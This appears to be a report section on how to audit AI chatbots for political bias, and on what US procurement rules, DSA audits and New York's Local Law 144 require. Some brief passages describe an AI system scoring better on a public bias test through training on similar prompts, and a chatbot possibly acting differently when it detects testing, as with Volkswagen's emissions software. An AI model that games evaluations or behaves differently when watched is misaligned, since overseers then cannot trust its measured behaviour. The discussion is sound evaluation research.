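A newer comparison found that ChatGPT's website and API still cite very different sites. Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, asked 117 shopping questions on each company's website and sent each question to the company's API within 0.3 seconds of capturing the website's answer. On average, only 12.0% of the sites that ChatGPT's website or API cited appeared in both answers. The average overlap between the ChatGPT and Gemini websites was 5.4%. Some of the difference is chance, because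 a chatbot may cite different sites when someone repeats a question. An auditor therefore also needs to know how much the cited sites overlap when the same website gets the same question twice.

Outsiders can rarely find out why test results differ from what users receive. In *Online Harms AI Audit*, Steel, Owen and Bridgman (2026) tried to get harmful content from ChatGPT and succeeded in 62% of attempts through the API and 38% in the app. They could not tell whether stronger safeguards in the app or a difference in models caused this, because the app mostly served a smaller model than the one they had tested through the API, and sometimes a larger one.

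### Updates without notice

A result can also go out of date while the model's name stays the same. In October 2025, Kirgis and colleagues tested the API version of GPT-5 with the same 14 opening prompts that the benchmark project Spiral-Bench had used in August, and compared the results. In August the model had shown roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour, such as pushing back or suggesting outside help. In October it showed roughly ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful behaviour. OpenAI presents this API version in its documentation as a way to evaluate the model people use in ChatGPT.

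It seems more likely that OpenAI changed GPT-5 than that the tests were set up differently. The August results came from Spiral-Bench itself, so a difference in set-up might explain part of the change, but it would probably have changed GPT-4o's results too, and those were about the same in both months. An auditor who had failed GPT-5 in August would have been publishing an outdated verdict by October, and no one had announced a change to the model.

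The obvious way to track what users receive is to keep testing. *Q&A* (Abazorius, 2026) describes the LLM Election Observatory, a dashboard on which MIT researchers tracked in real time how popular chatbots answered questions about the 2026 midterms. Carnegie Endowment (2026) recommends building systems that repeatedly question chatbots on many topics and record the answers, but acknowledges that this is expensive and complicated, especially across several languages and countries.

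Frequent testing also produces false alarms. An auditor who tests every week and reports a change whenever the score moves outside the usual 95% margin would report two or three changes a year even if the chatbot never changed. Rerunning the test before announcing a change would remove most of these false alarms.

### An audit through people's own accounts

Repeating a test doesn't help if the tested chatbot differs from the one people use. The Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton University criticises existing audits, including the MIT dashboard, for not considering how people use chatbots. ChatGPT's memory draws on a user's past conversations to tailor new answers, even if the user never asked it to remember anything. Two people who ask the same question may therefore get different answers, and a test through the API would not show this.

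Some researchers have studied personalisation with invented users. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) tested ChatGPT with three made-up user personas, and *AI Pandering* (2026) used language models with assigned politics to talk to ChatGPT and Grok. This method lets researchers know exactly what the chatbot has learned about each user. But, like test accounts on social media, invented users may reveal their politics much more or less clearly than real people do.

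The Princeton team sent political questions to ChatGPT through real users' accounts, using a browser extension that participants installed. It recruited 160 users from 31 October to 3 November 2026, just before the midterms, in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, which all had competitive Senate races. Some of the questions concerned the candidates' positions, the current administration or local election news. Others asked for advice, such as whom to vote for in Texas if the cost of living matters most.

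Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers did not tell ChatGPT, which could only infer it from earlier conversations. Before sharing an answer, participants could read it and hide anything personal.

The extension asked each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two model graders, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, received the four answers together in random order, without being told which were generated with memory on. They rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side).

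The team needed two answers in each setting because ChatGPT never gives exactly the same answer twice. If it had collected only one answer with memory and one without, any difference between them might have been chance. The extra answers show how large the chance differences are, so the researchers can subtract them:

memory effect = average gap between answers in different settings − average gap between answers in the same setting

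For example, suppose a Democrat's two answers without memory score −0.5 and 0, and the two with memory score −1 and −1.5. The four possible pairs of one answer with memory and one without have gaps of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5, which average 1. The gap between the two answers within each setting is 0.5, so the memory effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If memory made no difference, the four answers would differ only by chance. Over many users, the average gap between settings would then be no larger than the average gap within them, and the effect would be zero.

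All four answers come from the same account, the same question and the same few days, so none of these can explain the result. The design also removes some of the graders' bias, because a grader who rates every answer half a point too far to the left doesn't change the gaps between answers. The blinding may be imperfect, though, since details such as the user's job would reveal that memory was on.

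A gap has no direction, so the team also measured whether memory moved answers towards the user's own party. In the example, the average falls from −0.25 to −1.25, a shift of one point towards the Democrats. This counts as a shift towards a Democrat's own party, but would count as a shift away from a Republican's. Averaging the raw scores instead would have made leftward shifts among Democrats and rightward shifts among Republicans cancel out.

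Both effects were small:

- The gap between answers with and without memory was 0.12 standard deviations larger than the gap between two answers without memory. That is about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale.
- With memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's party.

Graders found that ChatGPT made an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seems to come from what the answers emphasise, because the team found no substantial differences in tone or sources. The Algorithms+Elections Project also reports that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

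A small average shift can hide large changes in individual answers. An average shift of 0.1 points could mean that almost every answer moves imperceptibly, or that one in thirty moves by three points. The team gives the example of a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy. The answer was rated 0 with memory off, but with memory on it was rated −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. For a Republican in Ohio who cared about prescription drug costs, turning memory on moved the rating from −1.5 to 0.

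The gap may have increased because memory made answers more varied without making them more partisan. The headline figure would rise in either case, because it uses only pairs without memory as its comparison. Greater variety alone could not explain a shift towards the user's own party, so that result is more informative, although its statistical support is weaker (p < 0.05, compared with p < 0.001 for the gap).

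The results are preliminary, and when the team reposted them on 18 November with the same headline figures, it warned that the numbers may change. They cover only one chatbot and people who were willing to install an extension. Turning memory off does not remove all personalisation, because a chatbot can often still see the user's name, rough location and usage data. The audit therefore measures only the effect of memory, and the total effect of personalisation could be larger.

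### What the company can influence

The audited company can also affect a result, sometimes without meaning to. Anthropic published its paired prompts so that others could use them, but this also makes them available to anyone who trains models. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, show how easily training on similar prompts can change the score. They generated 3,240 new pairs of prompts from the test's topics and types of task, along with answers deliberately slanted towards progressives or conservatives. They trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on these prompts and answers, then tested it on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs, which were not in the training material.

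| Version of the model | Pairs graded even-handed |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 82.0% |
| Trained on the slanted answers | 49.8% |
| Trained on the same answers, with each one's slant labelled, then told to be unbiased | 64.8% |

Harris and colleagues were studying how to limit the damage from biased training data, not how to beat the test. Training on a few thousand examples modelled on the public test lowered the score by 32 points. Labelling the same examples recovered 15 of those points, so both trained versions still did worse than the original. A developer who trained on fair answers to similar prompts could probably raise the score.

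That wouldn't necessarily be cheating. If the training makes a chatbot fairer on every subject, the test has been useful. But the score is misleading if it improves more than the chatbot does. An auditor can check for this by writing a private set of pairs on new topics. Suppose a chatbot is even-handed in 96% of the public pairs and 88% of the private ones. The private pairs might simply be harder, so the auditor also gives both sets to a model that came out before the test was public. If the older model scores 90% and 89%, difficulty explains about one point of the gap, and the other seven probably come from training on the test or something like it. An open-weight model works well for this comparison because the company can't withdraw it.

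A system may also behave differently when someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars, for example, had software that recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only while they lasted. A chatbot's behaviour could change without any dishonesty, because a question that looks like an exam question may get a more careful answer than the same question in the middle of an angry conversation. To reduce this risk, an auditor can use prompts that resemble those of ordinary users. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues took their shopping questions from real conversations and kept the spelling mistakes.

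Companies also have considerable control over who can test their chatbots and how. Wang and colleagues warn that terms of service may restrict automated use of a chatbot's website, even for research. Lipphardt and colleagues failed to automate their test and had to enter the prompts by hand. To avoid overloading the sites, Wang and colleagues sent no more than 150 questions every three hours. At that pace, the 2,700 prompts in Anthropic's test would take 54 hours for one chatbot, and five repetitions would take more than 11 days. Testing through the API is much easier, so outsiders have a strong incentive to test that version, even though most people don't use it.

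Finally, a company can dismiss a bad result with explanations that outsiders can't check. It may say that the test used unusual settings, that it has since fixed the problem, or that it can't reproduce the result, as OpenAI and Google told the Washington Post. These replies may well be true, but by then the version the auditor tested may no longer exist, and the company may not show the model's reasoning. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has not explained why ChatGPT's website and API cite different news sources. An auditor can at least record what happened. For each answer, Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues saved the page as the user would see it, a screenshot, and the underlying network traffic.

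### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What the company still controls | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private test set | Training on the public test | Which version the auditor tests | The auditor decides |
| Repeated, unannounced tests | Silent updates | Whether its terms allow automated testing | The auditor decides |
| Users' own accounts | What real people receive, including the effects of memory | What information about the cause it releases | The auditor decides, within the limits of participants' consent |
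| Data access under Article 40 | Internal data relevant to risks for society | The data it supplies, and objections on grounds such as trade secrets | Vetted researchers must commit to publishing |
| Embedded evaluators | Causes, and problems before release | The scope of the work and some redactions | Depends on the agreement |

Every prompt goes to the company's servers, so a private test set does not stay private for long and the auditor has to keep replacing the questions. Secrecy also prevents other people from checking whether the questions are slanted, though the auditor can publish each set after retiring it. Some questions have to stay the same across repeated tests, or a change in the score might only reflect a change in the questions. A mixture of fixed and new questions seems the best compromise.

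Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal right to internal data from the largest platforms and search engines, so they don't have to rely on a company's goodwill. They can request the data through a national regulator to study risks such as harm to elections. They must be independent of commercial interests and commit to publishing their results free of charge. The company can ask the regulator to amend a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security.

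ChatGPT came under these rules on 31 August 2026, when the European Commission classed it as a very large online search engine. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes the duties as applying to its search function. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) says the designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational side. If so, researchers could ask for data on which news sites ChatGPT links to, but perhaps not on whether its essays favour one side.

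A separate provision of Article 40 covers data already public on a platform. This probably helps less with chatbots than with social networks, because most chatbot conversations are private. Researchers also need to check the data they receive. Wang and colleagues warn that the data a platform supplies may not match what its users see, citing a 2026 study of Meta's and TikTok's data access under Article 40.

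Embedded evaluators could determine things that outsiders can only guess, such as which model the app served on a given day. Under the safety agreements of autumn 2026, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's four evaluators (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) each work within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

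The right to publish conclusions is worth much less if readers cannot see most of the key evidence, as with METR's November report on Anthropic. Delays can also matter. If an evaluator found in October that a chatbot was slanting its answers about an election, a report in December would be too late for voters.

A regulator who wants to know what users receive should probably start with an audit through users' own accounts, since no other method in the table observes this directly. Such an audit is too slow and expensive to repeat every week, but a small weekly test on the public website could show when the chatbot has changed enough to justify another audit. Embedded evaluators could then look for the cause of the change. Because outsiders would already have documented it, the company would find it harder to keep the problem out of the published report.

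## What proof do existing rules demand, and what verdict can an audit give?

After measuring what users receive, an auditor must draw a conclusion from the results. Accountants have standard types of conclusion, which differ in how much evidence they require and how much assurance they give. Rules on political neutrality, social media and hiring tools use some of these types, but often leave out something an auditor would need to apply them.

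### Levels of assurance and kinds of opinion

Under the IAASB's standard, an auditor can give reasonable or limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make a wrong conclusion acceptably unlikely and states the conclusion directly, for example "in our opinion, the chatbot meets the criterion". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work and says only that they came across nothing to suggest that the chatbot fails the criterion. People who read only the summary may not notice the difference.

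Suppose a contract requires a chatbot to treat at least 90% of paired requests even-handedly, and the auditor measures 93%. With 1,000 independent pairs, the margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the auditor can be fairly sure the true rate is above 90%. If the grader is also reliable, this result could support reasonable assurance. With 100 pairs, the margin is about 5 points, so the true rate could easily be 88%. The auditor has then found no sign of failure but couldn't responsibly say the chatbot passes. The standard doesn't set a confidence percentage for either level of assurance, so the auditor has to judge how much evidence is enough.

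The opinion itself can take four forms.

| Opinion | When the auditor gives it | Example for the 90% requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Positive, or unqualified | The evidence shows that the system meets the criterion in all important respects | 93% of 1,000 pairs are even-handed |
| Qualified | The system meets the criterion except for a specific failing or gap in the evidence | The chatbot passes in English, but the company blocked the tests in Spanish |
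| Negative, or adverse | The failings are serious and widespread | 70% of pairs are even-handed, with similar results on most topics |
| Disclaimer | The auditor lacks the evidence for any opinion | The company changed the model during the test and kept no record of which version answered |

Without the 90% requirement, the auditor would have a score but no basis for any of these opinions. The auditor could instead perform an "agreed-upon procedures" engagement, which means agreeing on a list of tests with the client and reporting the results without an opinion. For a contested norm, this is often more honest than giving an opinion, though some readers will still take the auditor's name on the report as approval.

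### What the US government asks its suppliers for

In July 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which set two "Unbiased AI Principles" for the large language models that federal agencies buy. That December the White House budget director issued memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), to tell agencies how to apply the principles.

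The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer truthfully when users want facts or analysis. They must prioritise historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. An auditor can test much of this with factual questions, including some on which the evidence conflicts.

The principle of ideological neutrality requires a model to be a "neutral, nonpartisan" tool that doesn't slant its answers towards "ideological dogmas". Developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as an example of a dogma, but the memorandum omits it.

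The word "intentionally" makes this principle much harder to audit. Paired prompts can reveal a slant, but they can't show that anyone put it there on purpose. To show intent, the auditor would need the system prompt, the instructions to the people who rated the model's answers, and probably interviews with staff. The exception for visible judgments is also a problem. If a company told its chatbot to argue for conservative policies and let users read the instruction, it might not breach the ban on encoding judgments, even though the chatbot would hardly be a nonpartisan tool. Two chatbots with the same score could therefore deserve different verdicts, depending on whether the slant was intended and disclosed.

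Agencies must ask every vendor for four things:

- an acceptable use policy
- a model, system or data card, which summarises matters such as training, risks and benchmark scores
- resources for users, such as tutorials
- a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles

An agency that wants more can ask about system prompts, content filters and any changes the vendor made to comply with foreign regulations. It can also ask for the results of the vendor's bias evaluations. Vought gives the example of a test with pairs of prompts on political topics. Where practicable, agencies should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as model weights. Their contracts must allow them to terminate if a vendor refuses to correct an identified breach. The requirements don't apply to national security systems, and the memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends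 it.

The memorandum sets no score or pass mark and doesn't require independent testing of models. An agency choosing between Anthropic and OpenAI might receive a percentage of even-handed pairs from Anthropic and an estimate of biased responses across all ChatGPT traffic from OpenAI. It would have no official way to compare the two figures or decide whether either was good enough. An auditor could give reasonable assurance that each vendor had run its test as described and reported the result correctly, but would have to invent a threshold to give an opinion on neutrality.

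There is a case for this flexibility. Agencies use language models for very different jobs, and Vought notes that truth-seeking will probably matter more than neutrality in a tool that summarises cybersecurity incidents. The buyer of such a tool would learn almost nothing from a pass mark for political essays. Many vendors also resell other companies' models and have limited information about them. Reports from users may also reveal problems that a test before purchase would miss.

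### From neutrality to "reasonable efforts"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies use, spent much of 2026 trying to write a neutrality requirement into a standard contract clause. Its March draft banned contractors from intentionally encoding ideological judgments and named DEI as a prohibited dogma. The law firm Baker Botts objected, in *GSA's New AI Clause*, that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The government might regard a company's tests for demographic bias as ideological, even though some state laws require them.

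The June draft dropped the reference to DEI but kept the ban. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the draft also allowed the government to run unannounced tests without disclosing its benchmarks in advance. But the IAASB's standard requires that the people who rely on an assurance report have access to the criteria. A contractor who had never seen the benchmark could hardly tell whether it was slanted. The government could largely avoid these problems by keeping only the prompts secret and disclosing the rest of the benchmark.

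The final clause took effect on 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, it covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data, and a formal rulemaking will follow. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the clause no longer bans embedding partisan or ideological judgments. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to design, train and configure the model to answer factual requests and to prioritise "accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". The requirement to acknowledge uncertainty remains.

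Under this change, a contractor might comply even if its model has a slant, provided it made a proper effort to prevent one. An auditor would therefore examine records of what the contractor tested, found and fixed, which are much easier to audit than neutrality.

But the government kept the right to assess models for bias, truthfulness and "unsolicited ideological content", and it can suspend a model at any time. These powers concern the model's output, regardless of the contractor's effort. Will also reports that contractors must tell the government within seven days about any material change that materially increases bias in the output. This requirement may be the most useful for measurement, because a contractor can't know that bias has increased unless it measured bias before the change. The clause doesn't define a material increase, so the contractor would have to choose and defend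 a test and a threshold.

The Pentagon went back to the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October that calls compliance with the two principles mandatory. The memo includes templates for choosing documents, requesting them from vendors and writing the contract, which military departments can adapt to the risk of each purchase. Like M-26-04, the guidance relies on information from contractors and allows for those further from the developer having less of it. The Department of Energy (2026) had issued its own instructions in May.

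In an earlier memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days and called them a primary criterion for buying AI. The templates that Harper describes deal with documents and contract language, not scores. R Street's *Tech leader* quotes a critic who asked what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an adversary's intentions or recommends which targets to prioritise.

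### Can a supplier promise neutrality?

Suppliers mainly objected that they can't control models they didn't build. In *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Will (2026) quotes the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a trade association, as saying that such contractors "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of how a third party's system behaves.

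This is a good argument against making suppliers guarantee a result, but a weaker one against making them report a result, since a reseller can send a thousand paired prompts to a model as easily as any other customer. The final clause seems to reflect roughly this distinction, since it calls for effort and documentation.

Civil liberties groups worried more about who would define the terms. In Will (2026), *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation supports testing models for bias but says she doesn't know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" means. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thinks an official could still use the clause to pressure a vendor, though he considers the final version much less open to political abuse than the drafts. Jessica Tillipman,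 a procurement law specialist, said "Hallelujah" when "unbiased AI principles" disappeared from most of the clause. But the executive order still binds the GSA, and contractors must still hand over documents about the principles on request.

The administration's supporters can point to evidence of a real problem. Hegseth argues that ideological tuning stops models from giving objectively truthful answers, and in the survey by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, both Democrats and Republicans perceived a left-leaning slant in chatbots' answers. A government can reasonably object to a slanted adviser. But "unsolicited ideological content" is undefined, so whoever is in office can decide which slants count, and a later administration could use the same wording against the opposite views. Publishing the test topics and scoring rules would protect vendors from this and make the government's concern easier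 to take seriously.

### What European auditors check

Unlike the US rules, the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires independent audits. Under Article 37, the largest platforms and search engines must hire an outside auditor at least once a year to check whether they comply with their duties under the Act. The European Commission wanted a "clear opinion", according to EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act*, and its rules require reasonable assurance. For each duty, the auditor reaches a conclusion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. According to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), the auditor must recommend changes if an opinion isn't positive.

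Almost every company fails its audit overall. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* reports that in the 2025 round, 19 services got a negative opinion, Snapchat got a positive one with comments, and the pornography site Stripchat got a fully positive one. Yet KPMG (2026), whose firms carry out some of these audits, calculates that only 6% of the individual conclusions that year were negative. If a company had 60 duties and a 6% chance of failing each one independently, it would pass all of them only about 2% of the time. Readers therefore learn very little from the overall opinion and have to look at the separate conclusions.

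Some auditors have added finer grades. The 2025 audit report on the Play app store, which Google (2025) published, uses "negative – except for" to mark partial compliance and separately shows where Google has since fixed the problem or plans to. This grade resembles an accountant's qualified opinion.

The duties closest to viewpoint fairness are among the vaguest. Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA require companies to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including risks to civic discourse and elections. *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) reviews the 19 audit reports from the 2024 round and finds that auditors mostly checked procedures, such as whether a company had documented its risk assessment and linked each risk to a countermeasure. Most conclusions were "positive" or "positive with comments".

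Companies must assess risks before they launch any feature likely to have a "critical impact". The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies for deciding when this applies. They didn't say whether any particular feature should have been assessed, because that would have required them to define "critical impact". In practice, this meant the companies largely set the standard for their own audits.

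A company can do well on such a check without closely examining its own feed. The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) compared the companies' 2025 risk reports with their 2024 reports and found no meaningful progress in how they handled civic discourse and elections. According to EPD, companies still mostly blamed outsiders for the risks and rarely considered how their own services might contribute.

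Recommender transparency looks easier to audit. Under Article 27 of the DSA, a platform's terms must state in plain language the main parameters of its recommendation system and why some matter more than others. An auditor could read the terms to confirm that they list these parameters. To check whether the list is true, the auditor would have to change a listed parameter on test accounts and see whether the feed responds. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, examined 19 audit reports and found significant problems in how auditors verified companies' transparency practices.

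Auditors also interpret the same duty differently. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors checked whether eight platforms let influencers label paid content. Their interpretations and the rigour of their tests varied, but they found all eight compliant.

### When the auditor withholds an opinion

The audits of X show how much can depend on the auditor. In the 2024 round, X's auditor, the consultancy FTI, was the only one to reach negative conclusions on a company's handling of systemic risks. It found basic gaps in how X had assessed its recommendation system's influence on those risks. Under its policy "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach", X leaves more borderline posts up but shows them to fewer people. FTI criticised X for presenting this policy only as a way to reduce risk, without considering whether it might also create some. FTI gave no conclusion on whether X had kept the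 documents behind its risk assessments, because it couldn't verify that they existed.

Albert reports that X refused to act on FTI's recommendations about systemic risks, citing the Commission's open investigation and the chance that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the 2025 round, X hired a different firm, BDO, which gave no conclusion on the duties the Commission was investigating.

BDO was following advice from an industry group, the European Contact Group, to which EY, Deloitte and KPMG also belong. The group reasons that the Commission may hold important evidence the auditor hasn't seen. AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok had received disclaimers on systemic risks in 2024 for the same reason. This goes beyond the usual purpose of a disclaimer, which is to report that the auditor couldn't get enough evidence. Financial auditors don't normally refuse an opinion just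 because a regulator is investigating their client, though they may draw attention to the investigation. Albert suspects the underlying reason is fear of liability, and cites a legal scholar who doubts that the disclaimers are lawful.

X was one of only two companies among the 19 to change auditors, and the change took it from some negative conclusions to none. This doesn't prove that X was looking for a milder auditor, since companies change auditors for many reasons and some EU audit rules even require it.

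Withheld conclusions may also make the overall results look better than they are. KPMG reports that the share of negative conclusions fell from 11% in 2024 to 6% in 2025, while the share of positive ones rose from 72% to 79%. Together with the "positive with comments" conclusions, these shares add up to 100% in both years, so KPMG apparently left out the duties on which auditors gave no conclusion. If so, each switch from a negative conclusion to no conclusion would lower the negative share and raise the positive one, even if compliance had not improved.

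Reports from the 2026 round are now coming out, and *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) offers a searchable library of them. OpenAI will have to hire an auditor too, now that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine. That auditor will have to decide how a company can show that it has assessed the risks a chatbot's answers pose to civic discourse.

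### A narrow number in New York

New York City took the opposite approach to the DSA's broad duties. Since July 2023 it has enforced Local Law 144, under which employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The central measure is simple:

impact ratio = selection rate for a group ÷ selection rate for the most selected group

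If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Federal guidelines have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as possible evidence of discrimination, but the city's Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40 and still comply with it, though the employer might well be breaking other laws. Like an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the audit produces a number but no verdict. The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability.

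Two auditors with the same data should get nearly the same ratios, so the law avoids most disputes about measurement. Few employers seem to have published these ratios. Student investigators checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and each employer initially decides whether its own tool does. An outsider can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one that doesn't need an audit.

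In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit that judged the city's enforcement ineffective. The responsible department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in the period under review. Three quarters of the test calls that state auditors made to the city's helpline about these tools never reached the department. The department found one case of non-compliance among the 32 companies it reviewed, while the state auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

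### Do these audits lend cover?

Critics call audits "audit-washing" when they make a company look accountable without changing what it does. None of the four sets of rules contains an external threshold for fairness.

| Rule | What it requires | Pass mark for fairness | Main evidence | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Truth-seeking and neutrality | None | Vendors' documents | Purchase, correction or termination |
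| GSA clause | Reasonable efforts at accuracy and objectivity | None | Contractors' records and any government tests | Continued use or suspension |
| DSA, Article 37 | Compliance with each duty | None, though some platforms define their own benchmarks | Companies' documents and auditors' tests | A positive or negative conclusion, or none |
| Local Law 144 | Published impact ratios | None | Records of whom the tool selected | A number |

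The charge is convincing for Europe's systemic-risk audits. A company can truthfully announce a positive conclusion on civic discourse even if the auditor checked little more than the company's paperwork, and most of the public will never read the audit's method. The charge also applies to the US rules. An agency that has collected the four required documents can say that it bought an unbiased model, even if no one has tested the model for bias.

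The usual reply is that published criteria and repeated measurement still constrain companies, because outsiders can compare a company's claims from year to year and expose contradictions. New York's state auditors could find 17 possible cases of noncompliance where the city had found one because Local Law 144 specifies what employers must publish. If the law had only required employers to "hire fairly", the two sides could have argued indefinitely. FTI's report also put specific criticisms of X on the record, and the DSA required X to explain publicly why it wouldn't act on them.

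Yet X could simply explain itself and carry on. The Commission fined the company €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules, but it relied on its own investigation. In New York, the published rules made violations easier to find, but someone still had to look for them. So the reply holds only if the criterion is specific enough for an outsider to repeat the measurement, and somebody other than the audited company is willing to act on a bad result. The systemic-risk audits mostly fail the first condition, and Local Law 144 has mostly failed the second.

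Companies' freedom to choose their auditor weakens the constraint further. Regulators could reduce this effect without choosing the auditors themselves, by requiring each new auditor to review the previous one's negative findings and state whether the company has fixed them. Under such a rule, BDO would have had to address the gaps that FTI found in X's assessment of its recommendation system, or explain publicly what evidence BDO lacked.
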